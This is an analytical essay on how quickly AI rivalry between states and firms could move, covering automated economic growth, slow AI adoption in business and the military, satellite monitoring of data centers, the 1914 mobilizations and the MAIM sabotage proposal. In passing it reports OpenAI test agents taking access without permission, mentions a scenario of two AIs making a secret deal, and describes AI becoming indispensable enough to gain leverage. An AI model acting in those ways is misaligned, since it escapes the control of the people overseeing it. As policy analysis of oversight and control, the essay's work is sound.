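After two years, the first power produces about five times as much as at the start and the second 2.2 times as much, so the first is ahead by a factor of 2.2. After five years, its lead is more than sevenfold. One consequence, according to Forethought's summary of the interview with Binder, is that competition makes it hard for anyone to choose slow growth. As another commenter on Part 1 pointed out, consumers don't have to want the extra goods, because an arms race can absorb any amount of production.

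But this example starts from two economies that have already completed the changeover. In Part 2, with a half-year construction delay, saving half of output instead of the maximum useful amount postpones the first doubling only from 4.1 to 4.3 years. Extra savings hardly help while machine factories and power plants are the bottleneck. Two rivals that automated at the same time would therefore stay close for about four years, even if one was much more willing to sacrifice consumption.

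A head start works similarly. Binder writes that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles annually means four times the production. At the beginning, however, two years isn't enough to double energy output. What a country already makes may matter more in this period than how much it saves. China produces about half of the world's steel, so it would probably start closer to the fastest-growing mix than the United States would. Binder couldn't find reliable Chinese data, but he expects China's maximum growth rate to be somewhat higher too, because its industry relies more on labor.

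Faster growth also leaves a country exposed for a time. Suppose the power that reinvests half its output spends the other half on weapons, while its faster-growing rival builds none. After two years, the slower grower has weapons worth about one and a half years of its original output. If both sides then make only weapons, the faster grower needs nearly seven months to catch up. The slower grower is therefore better armed for more than two and a half years. It knows that this advantage is about to disappear, which gives it a strong incentive to attack early unless nuclear weapons deter it.

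Part 2 simplifies its calculations with the turnpike theorem, a result from economics. According to the theorem, the fastest way to produce a lot of anything in the long run is to expand general industry first and switch to the desired product near the end. A government that wanted an overwhelming arsenal would spend years building machine tools, steel mills and power plants, just like one that wanted better housing. Until the switch, foreign observers could watch its industry grow without learning what it was for.

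### Whether people could keep up

People could see the growth itself if they didn't rely on official statistics. The American government surveys industry for its most detailed input-output tables every five years, and the latest full set covers 2017. An economy that doubled every 14 months would grow about 200-fold in the nine years since. Satellite images would be more useful, since a country can't easily hide millions of robots or a doubling of its power supply.

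Responding in time is harder. Suppose a government takes six months to agree on a response after it notices a rival's expansion. How much the rival grows in the meantime depends on its doubling time:

| Stage | Doubling time | Growth during six months |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling, from Part 2 | 4.3 years | 8 percent |
| Automated economy with today's methods | 14 months | 35 percent |
| Methods chosen for robot labor, fastest case | 4 months | 2.8-fold |
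| Slow end of Part 4's range for solar power | 1 month | 64-fold |

In the first stage, governments could follow the race with their ordinary procedures, because a rival would change little during a six-month disagreement. At a doubling time of 14 months, they could still respond, but an annual budget would be out of date before they had spent it. A treaty that capped each side's factories at a fixed number would also become outdated during negotiations, so it would have to limit growth rates instead.

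If industry doubled every four months, a government that took six months to respond would face a rival nearly three times as large as the one it had planned for. Once industry doubled every month, no institution that needed six months to decide could keep up, so governments would have to agree on limits in the slower years before then.

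## How slowly firms and armed forces put AI to use

However fast automated factories could multiply, someone must first let an AI run one. An AI can act through a firm or a government only if that body has given it access, such as a password or a connection to a radar, and authority, meaning permission to act without asking. An AI that can read a bank's accounts but can't move money could advise the bank in a conflict but couldn't fight the conflict itself.

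Slow adoption limits the pace of AI rivalry because organizations usually give AI access and authority a little at a time and can stop if something goes wrong. It doesn't slow an AI that takes access without permission, as OpenAI's test agents did at Hugging Face.

### Why factories took 40 years to use electricity well

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the electric dynamo in a paper that became the standard account of why useful inventions spread slowly. New York and London had power stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity had made business more efficient, according to the history site HNN.

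A steam-powered factory ran its whole production line from one huge engine. Drive belts, all moving at the same speed, carried the power to floors stacked around it. Owners who only swapped the engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the building around the work.

Electric lighting and motors reached the halfway mark in adoption only in the 1920s. David's explanation, quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, is that it was unprofitable to replace factories that still worked. Suppose factories last 40 years and equal numbers wear out each year. If owners switch from steam to electricity only when they have to rebuild, half of all factories still run on steam after 20 years, however good the motors are.

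Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons. But the factory owners David studied wanted to make money, so they had no reason to install a motor that didn't save them any. A company or government in a conflict might give an AI authority even at a financial loss if doing so let it act sooner than its rival.

### Firms that use AI and firms that let it act alone

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since 2023. At first 3.7 percent had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 percent had (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, which raised the figure to about 17 percent. By early October 2026 it was 24.6 percent, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied.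 If the share keeps growing by about eight percentage points a year, half of American firms will use AI by late 2029.

The trend has become harder to follow. Willison (2026) points out in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that, because of an executive order, the bureau now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence". In the first two surveys with the new wording, 24.2 and 25.0 percent of businesses said they did, so the change doesn't seem to have affected the answers much.

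Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. In Willison's average of six surveys up to October, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21 to 24 percent of those with fewer than 50. Use also varies by industry. In May, about 40 percent of firms in the information sector and 34 percent in finance and insurance used AI, compared with 14 percent in retail, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

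Other measures give much higher figures. Spending records from Ramp, a corporate payments company, show that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), though Ramp's customers may not resemble the average firm. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69 percent of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years.

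Employees may also adopt AI before their employers do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025, while about 41 percent of people said they used generative AI for work. Employees may therefore have given an AI access to some firms' documents without those firms deciding to allow it.

None of these surveys counts the firms that let AI act unsupervised. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest official evidence, from extra questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the 18 percent of firms that used AI, 66 percent used it only to help people with their tasks. At most 34 percent of users, or about 6 percent of all firms, had therefore replaced any task with AI. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71 percent had replaced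 only a small number, so fewer than 2 percent of all firms had replaced more.

Even this overstates unsupervised use, because a person may still check the work of an AI that has replaced a worker. But only about one in ten of the businesses contacted answered the survey, and AI agents have improved since then.

### Why more coding has produced little more software

Firms that do use AI may not get much faster overall. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers, combining their public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub with records of which AI tools they used. They compared developers who had started using a tool with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer raised the gain to 140 percent, and also adding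 agents that work on their own raised it to 180 percent.

Most of this gain never reached users. According to MIT Sloan, the 180 percent increase in coding led to 50 percent more projects and only 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total app use.

They attribute the loss to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and at zero it can't do so at all. Economists have a standard formula for such cases. If coding grows by a factor c while human effort stays the same, releases grow by a factor of

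(a × c^(−3) + 1 − a)^(−1/3),

where a is the importance of coding and the exponent follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. Setting a at 0.57 reproduces the study's result, because a 2.8-fold increase in coding then gives 1.3 times as many releases. With unlimited coding, releases would still rise only 1.32-fold. On these assumptions, better coding tools have almost nothing left to add until people work differently or hand over more of the remaining steps.

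A company that writes software to attack a rival can skip some of those steps, such as winning customers and meeting app store rules. The 30 percent figure therefore probably understates how much AI could speed up a cyber operation.

### Eight obstacles to autonomous drones

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) uses autonomous drones to explain why the American military adopts AI slowly. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wrote the study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. In one of his examples, the US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. The table lists his eight obstacles, with an example of each and what he expects would happen to that obstacle in an all-out war with an equal, such as China.

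| Obstacle | Example | In an all-out war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models perform about 30 percent worse on small onboard computers than in the lab | More money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
| Culture | The Army kept a program pairing helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, though some units had been leaving the drones behind | Resistance at first, then change |
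| Bureaucracy | A program called Replicator promised thousands of drones within two years and delivered hundreds | Much faster |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones | Among the first obstacles to fall |
| Industry | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | The worst shortages would last |
| Testing | The Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, flew in 2013 but needed six more years of development and testing | Faster, with some minimum standard |
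| Integration | Ukraine received its first F-16s 15 months after the United States agreed to the transfer, and needed several more months to fly them consistently | Still slow |
| Oversight | Pilots have waited between five minutes and an hour for permission to fire | Faster, but people would keep the final say |

The U.S. Army's effort to pair drones with Apache helicopters shows how an army can own a technology for years without learning to use it. In Iraq in 2006, a unit that paired them raised its mission success rate from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. The Army later chose the Shadow drone for the same job because it was familiar. But the Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the helicopters could handle, and pilots were too busy to manage it. Officers had few ways to report that the idea was failing, and the Army rewarded units that persisted with it.

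Replicator failed because of ordinary procurement problems. It used the services' existing budgets, so it had to buy through their existing contracts. One office was responsible for its main drone's aircraft and another for the munition it carried. That drone cost about $100,000, while many of Ukraine's cost less than $1,000.

One person can delay the use of an AI system even after it has been delivered. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The delay may have left the ship less capable, but it also kept unfamiliar software out of a battle.

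Drones are among the hardest technologies for armed forces to adopt, as Steckler acknowledges. Software needs no batteries or catapults, so an army can adopt it much faster, as American forces did with Maven. All the examples except Ukraine's are American, though China's armed forces have also had trouble connecting their systems.

### What war speeds up

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. It has since cut this to as little as two weeks. Ukrainian units can take this risk because the drones are cheap and plentiful. A soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". The United States has also moved quickly. SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees, won a contract for the LUCAS attack drone in the summer of 2025, and American forces were using it in combat less than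 a year later.

Both examples involve buying equipment faster, which is different from giving machines authority. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and every uncrewed system there still needs at least one operator. AI navigation has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, but a person usually picks the target. Four years of war have shortened the wait for new weapons far more than they have reduced human control.

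The Pentagon has been removing obstacles to adopting AI even without an all-out war. On May 1, 2026, it raised the number of leading AI suppliers allowed on its most secret networks from one to eight, according to War on the Rocks, but it didn't expand its testing and legal staff to match. The advocacy group ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) contrasts the defense secretary's call to adopt AI at "wartime speed" with the slower pace of Congress, and asks for a law requiring human involvement in decisions to kill. Without such a law, the Pentagon can loosen much of its oversight by changing a policy.

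### Companies that adopt AI fastest

AI companies are far ahead of everyone else in putting AI to use. Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing (also reported in LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). Between February and August, Claude came to lead 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), while the share of American firms using AI at all rose by only about five percentage points.

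Competition is one reason firms might adopt AI quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as an admission that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A company in that position can't wait until its old ways of working stop being useful before it replaces them.

Yet Anthropic has the same bottleneck as other software developers. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck. People can still set much of the pace when AI writes nearly all of a company's code, at least until the company automates the review too.

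Agents may also spread faster than earlier tools because they need less reorganization. Factory owners had to rebuild to get the most out of electricity, but an agent can use the accounts, files and programs a firm's employees already use. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects that coding agents work on has more than doubled since late 2025, and people who use its own agent spend about 20 hours a week with it.

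An AI agent may add little to a firm's productivity if the firm doesn't change how it works, just as an electric motor added little to a factory designed for steam power. This hardly matters in a conflict, because a firm can give an agent control of its bank account in a few minutes, and the agent can then empty the account whether or not it has made the firm more productive. Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that firms have not given agents authority.

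Trading firms have long let programs buy and sell without human approval. Trading suits this kind of delegation because a firm can measure the results in money within seconds and cap its losses in advance, though Knight Capital failed to connect its cap to the controls that could block orders. Most of these programs are much simpler than today's AI models, but they have more authority than almost any AI agent in an ordinary office.

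### The few organizations that matter

Few organizations control the main markets, networks, weapons and AI models, so the average firm is a poor guide to how much slow adoption restrains AI rivalry. The Census Bureau draws its survey from about 1.2 million businesses, so its adoption rate would not visibly change if the ten most powerful handed all their decisions to AI.

Slow adoption also gives only limited protection to the organizations that adopt slowly. A hospital that has given AI no authority can't attack anyone with it, but a rival's AI can still attack the hospital. Slow adoption limits attacks only if the organizations able to attack are themselves slow to adopt AI.

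Slow adoption has so far partly kept AI rivalry at a pace humans can follow. AI companies still leave decisions about training and releasing models to people, and nuclear powers have kept people in charge of launching nuclear weapons. Both could change these policies much faster than they could build a factory, so the policies are a weaker constraint than a shortage of electrical transformers.

Uneven adoption can also make a conflict more likely. Suppose one country needs two years to build AI into its armed forces and its rival needs five. If both start today, the faster country has an advantage from the end of the second year to the end of the fifth. If it expected a war anyway, it might prefer to fight during those three years, while its rival might prefer to fight before they begin. Steckler warns that a country at war with a faster adopter may not have time to catch up.

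There is little evidence that such an advantage would be decisive. Russia got ahead of Ukraine in some kinds of drone warfare while Ukrainian leaders were still skeptical, but Ukraine adapted during the fighting. American forces had a huge advantage over Iran in AI targeting, but it didn't win them the war. Still, a government might strike because it believed its lead was decisive, and find out it was wrong only after the war had started.

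### Figures that would show the brake failing

The overall adoption rate would be a late and unreliable alarm. Several narrower figures would give better warning:

- **Replaced tasks.** Fewer than 2 percent of American firms had replaced more than a small number of tasks with AI last winter. A rise to 10 percent within a year would mean that firms were handing over work much faster than they had been adopting AI.
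- **Software releases.** If releases began to grow nearly as fast as coding, developers would probably have removed many of the human steps in between.
- **Research speed.** If Anthropic's research became several times faster, people would no longer be setting the pace in the way they did in August.
- **Surprise.** In 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14 percent. By late 2025 their forecasts were about right, according to TechInformed. Bonney and colleagues then reported that firms expected the rate to reach about 22 percent by the fall of 2026, and it passed 24. A much larger overshoot would suggest that competition was overriding their caution.
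- **Drones per pilot.** An army that sent out attack drones in far larger numbers than its pilots could supervise would have handed over the authority that Ukraine has kept.

The most useful figure would be the largest payment, trade or attack that each major organization lets software carry out without a person's approval. The surveys of AI adoption don't measure it. A financial regulator could start by asking the twenty largest trading firms and banks for their figures every quarter.

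## Whether slow execution leaves time to stop a move

If a factory takes four years to build, a rival has that long to object. The time is useful only if the rival notices the factory, understands what it is for and can still stop it.

### What people can see from space

The largest AI projects are fairly easy to notice, as Epoch AI's public database of data centers shows. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Epoch AI looks for three milestones at each site: the first work on the ground, the first sign that the site is drawing power, and one gigawatt of capacity. These projects take at least a year to go from construction to operation, so anyone who follows the database gets a long warning.

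But researchers have to know where to look. Epoch AI finds sites partly through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts, according to its *Methodology*. American companies like to announce their data centers and usually have to apply for permits, whereas a government that built in secret would avoid publicity. Public listings also vary in accuracy and completeness, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. An intelligence agency that can search a whole country would probably still find a site that uses as much power as a city.

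Satellites can't detect a password theft, a backdoor in a software update, or a secret deal between two AIs like the one in the competing-AIs scenario. Such moves can also take months, and the spies in Mandiant's investigations often went unnoticed for that long.

Better AI methods are also hard to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than the leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Jason Ross Arnold concludes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments can't judge a rival's progress just by counting chips and data centers. They also need to follow its algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data, which photographs can't show.

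### Seeing a project without knowing its purpose

A data center used to train a dangerous model may look the same from above as one used to answer customers' questions. Its purpose can also change without any construction. The buildings stayed the same when Anthropic took over the first Colossus site from SpaceX.

Arnold gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud service. That mistake could lead them to sabotage a harmless project. If they instead missed a powerful new model design, they might not respond at all. A country that was ahead would also have reason to spread false information to seem behind. Outsiders need an inspector, a spy or an informer to find out what the computers are doing.

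### The mobilizations of 1914

The start of the First World War is the clearest historical case of a slow, visible move that nobody stopped. European armies had to mobilize before they could fight, calling up reservists and taking them to the border by train. Stephen Van Evera's MIT lecture notes, *The Origins of the First World War, Part I*, cite estimates that mobilization made the French and Russian armies about 2.5 times as large and the German and Austro-Hungarian armies about 2.8 times as large. Assembling them took days to weeks, and no great power could hide it for long.

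The crisis began on June 28, when a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. On July 5 and 6 Germany privately promised to support Austria-Hungary in a war against Serbia, even if Russia joined in. 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, by the historian Annika Mombauer, describes how the two governments then sent their main decision-makers on holiday to appear calm. Other governments expected a reaction, but they did not learn how severe it would be until July 23, when Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum designed to be unacceptable. Britain entered the war on August 4, so the other powers had only the last 12 days of a 37-day crisis to respond.

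| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 25 to 26 | Russia secretly starts preparing to mobilize, and Germany finds out within a day or two |
| July 28 | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| July 29 | Russia announces a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary |
| July 30, about 3 a.m. | The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, urges Austria-Hungary to accept a compromise |
| July 30, 1 p.m. | Moltke, the head of the German general staff, demands an end to the peace effort |
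| July 30, 4 p.m. | Russia secretly orders full mobilization |
| August 1 | Germany orders mobilization and goes to war with Russia |
| August 4 | German troops invade Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany |

The Germans noticed Russia's preparations almost at once but mistook them for a bluff, and Bethmann still wasn't sure on July 30, according to Marc Trachtenberg's essay in Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), *New Light on 1914?*.

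Leaders also misunderstood their own armies' plans. Van Evera writes that Russian ministers agreed in principle to a partial mobilization because their generals hadn't told them it was impossible. Bethmann learned only on July 31 that the German plan began with a surprise attack on the Belgian city of Liège. That left him almost no time to consider how invading a neutral country would affect his hopes of keeping Britain out of the war.

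Austria-Hungary's slow army even made diplomacy harder. It wouldn't be ready to attack Serbia until August 12, so Germany urged Austria-Hungary to declare war early, before mediators could arrange a settlement. Most of Europe was at war more than a week before the attack was due to begin.

### How far the timetables bound the leaders

The historian A. J. P. Taylor called this a "war by timetable". The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* summarizes his argument that nobody could stop a mobilization once it had started without wrecking the whole plan. Barbara Tuchman similarly wrote that Europe's leaders tried to back away, but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

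The best evidence for this view comes from August 1. A misunderstanding by the German ambassador in London had raised hopes that Britain might stay neutral, and the Kaiser wanted to send the army east against Russia instead of west against France. According to *Railroads During Mobilization*, Moltke answered that this would produce an "unorganized mass of armed men" without proper food or supplies.

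Austria-Hungary had a similar problem. Its planners had repeatedly promised that they could redirect one group of troops without difficulty until at least the fifth day of mobilization. But when the time came, they announced that the forces meant to face Russia couldn't begin mobilizing before August 4, as Rauchensteiner describes in *The First World War*.

Other historians put more weight on what leaders wanted. Holger Herwig writes in *The Marne, 1914* that no government mentioned an unstoppable timetable when it decided on war. Mombauer argues that Austria-Hungary had ruled out a diplomatic victory in advance and that every great power chose not to back down. Dale Copeland thinks Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement, so the order of the mobilizations hardly matters.

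Trachtenberg largely accepts that Russia's full mobilization cut short negotiations that would normally have led to an agreement. But he points out that military preparations had also prompted those negotiations. Bethmann pressed Austria-Hungary to compromise only after he learned of Russia's partial mobilization, though Van Evera notes that a British warning the same evening may have been the reason.

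Fear of falling behind may have mattered more than the trains. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, and allowed six weeks to do it (Sass, 2014, *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*). A Russian head start of five days would use up about an eighth of that time. Moltke warned in late July that the military situation was "becoming from day to day more unfavorable for us". Some French generals feared that Germany could mobilize in secret for a week, which was actually impossible.

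The evidence suggests that leaders could have stopped until about July 29 and that several didn't want to. After that, stopping became much harder even for those who wanted to. Van Evera thinks that by July 30 the German, Russian and French mobilizations were each enough to cause a war, so halting any two of them would not have prevented it.

### A plan to sabotage AI projects in time

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the best-known proposal for using the slow phase of an AI project to stop it. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let that rival gain sole control of superintelligence. If every state knows this, each has a reason to hold back. The authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

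The plan depends on AI projects being visible, vulnerable and slow to protect. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that leading data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. It adds that a developer that tried to protect its buildings, secrets and chip supply at once would fall behind its competitors.

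States would begin with milder sabotage and escalate if the rival continued. For example, cyberattacks might come before missile strikes. The plan also recommends building data centers in remote areas, where a strike would be less likely to kill civilians.

Critics' main objections are that it is unclear what should trigger an attack, that rivals may not see the danger in time, and that sabotage could start a war.

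The clearest red line in the plan is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs develop the next generation of AI without people. David Abecassis objects that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years by most projections, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if inspections let them check compliance. They add that red lines can work without being precise. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid to test the limit.

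Companies automate their research gradually, as Anthropic is doing with Claude, whereas a blackout happens on a particular day. That makes it hard to say when a rival should attack, and a government that waits until the automation is complete may act too late.

**Hidden progress.** Arnold points out that at least a dozen American labs are developing advanced models, some at several sites, and that a breakthrough could come before a rival's spies understand it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their plan. That is true, but it doesn't show that rivals would see a breakthrough in time to sabotage it. Weak security at most labs should make spying easier, but a spy who can monitor a project can probably also steal from it, which might speed up the rival's own program.

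Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND worry that a state might attack too early on bad intelligence. Arnold describes how two frightened states could each decide to strike first because each expects the other to, which resembles Moltke's reasoning in 1914. Rehman and his colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat would still help, because a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

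They also argue that MAIM doesn't need the threat of retaliation that nuclear deterrence relies on, because the sabotage comes before the rival has its weapon. In September 2025 they compared MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. Five months later, the United States and Israel began a full bombing campaign against Iran. The earlier, more limited attacks hadn't prevented a larger war, whatever part the nuclear program played in the decision to start it.

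The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites during that war showed that data centers are easy to damage, but an AI company with several large sites could keep operating if it lost one. A saboteur might have to attack all of them at once to stop the company, and the company's government would be much more likely to treat that as the start of a war.

### Slow moves that nobody wants to reverse

An AI, or the company that controls it, could also gain power by becoming too useful to remove. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that automated systems may become "indispensable". Nobody would have to hide this, because each step saves money and people welcome it.

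Suppose, with invented numbers, that a power company employs 100 controllers who can run the grid by hand. An AI does the work more cheaply, so the company doesn't replace the ten controllers who leave each year. Training a new controller takes two years, and each controller can teach one person at a time.

| Years since the change began | Controllers left | Time needed to get back to 100 |
|---|---|---|
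| 5 | 50 | 2 years |
| 7 | 30 | 4 years |
| 8 | 20 | 6 years |
| 9 | 10 | 8 years |
| 10 | 0 | Nobody left to teach |

The company saves the same amount with each group that leaves, so its accounts don't show that the later departures are more dangerous. It could detect the problem by measuring how long it would take to go back, but few businesses have a reason to do that. A company that kept all 100 controllers would also have higher costs than its competitors. Regulators could remove that disadvantage by requiring every power company to keep a minimum number of controllers.

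People can depend on a service without losing control to its provider, as they have with electricity for a century. Dependence on an AI becomes dangerous when the AI or its owner could threaten to withdraw it to get something else, or when officials suspect it is unsafe but can't do without it. A working alternative greatly reduces the danger, as the manual controls in Ukraine's old power stations did when hackers attacked the grid.

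### When a slow phase is long enough to use

People can't make much use of the time to intervene until they understand what they have detected. Suppose a data center takes 24 months to build. Satellites show it in month 3, and an informer reveals in month 20 that its owner will use it to attack rivals' networks. If the rivals need six months to agree on a response, they will agree two months after the data center is finished, even though they could see the site for 21 months of its construction.

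A slow phase therefore gives people time to stop a project only if they learn its purpose early enough. For data centers, this probably requires agreeing on inspections before construction starts, because satellite images can show a site's size but not what its chips are used for.

It must also be possible to stop a move partway. In 1914 the Kaiser asked for a smaller war, but his generals had no plan for one. A government that wants to be able to pause an AI project, or switch a power grid back to human control, needs to practice doing so beforehand. The officials who would give the order also need to know what the plan involves, which Bethmann didn't.

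If a country pauses its project while its rival continues, its position worsens each day, which was Moltke's complaint about Russia. To avoid leaving one side exposed, both would have to pause together, and each would have to be able to check that the other had done so.

Finally, somebody must be willing to give up the benefits of continuing. This is hardest when the move is profitable and has done no harm yet, so it helps to set a limit in advance, such as a minimum number of trained controllers. If the power company in the example kept 50 controllers, it could still return to full human control within two years.
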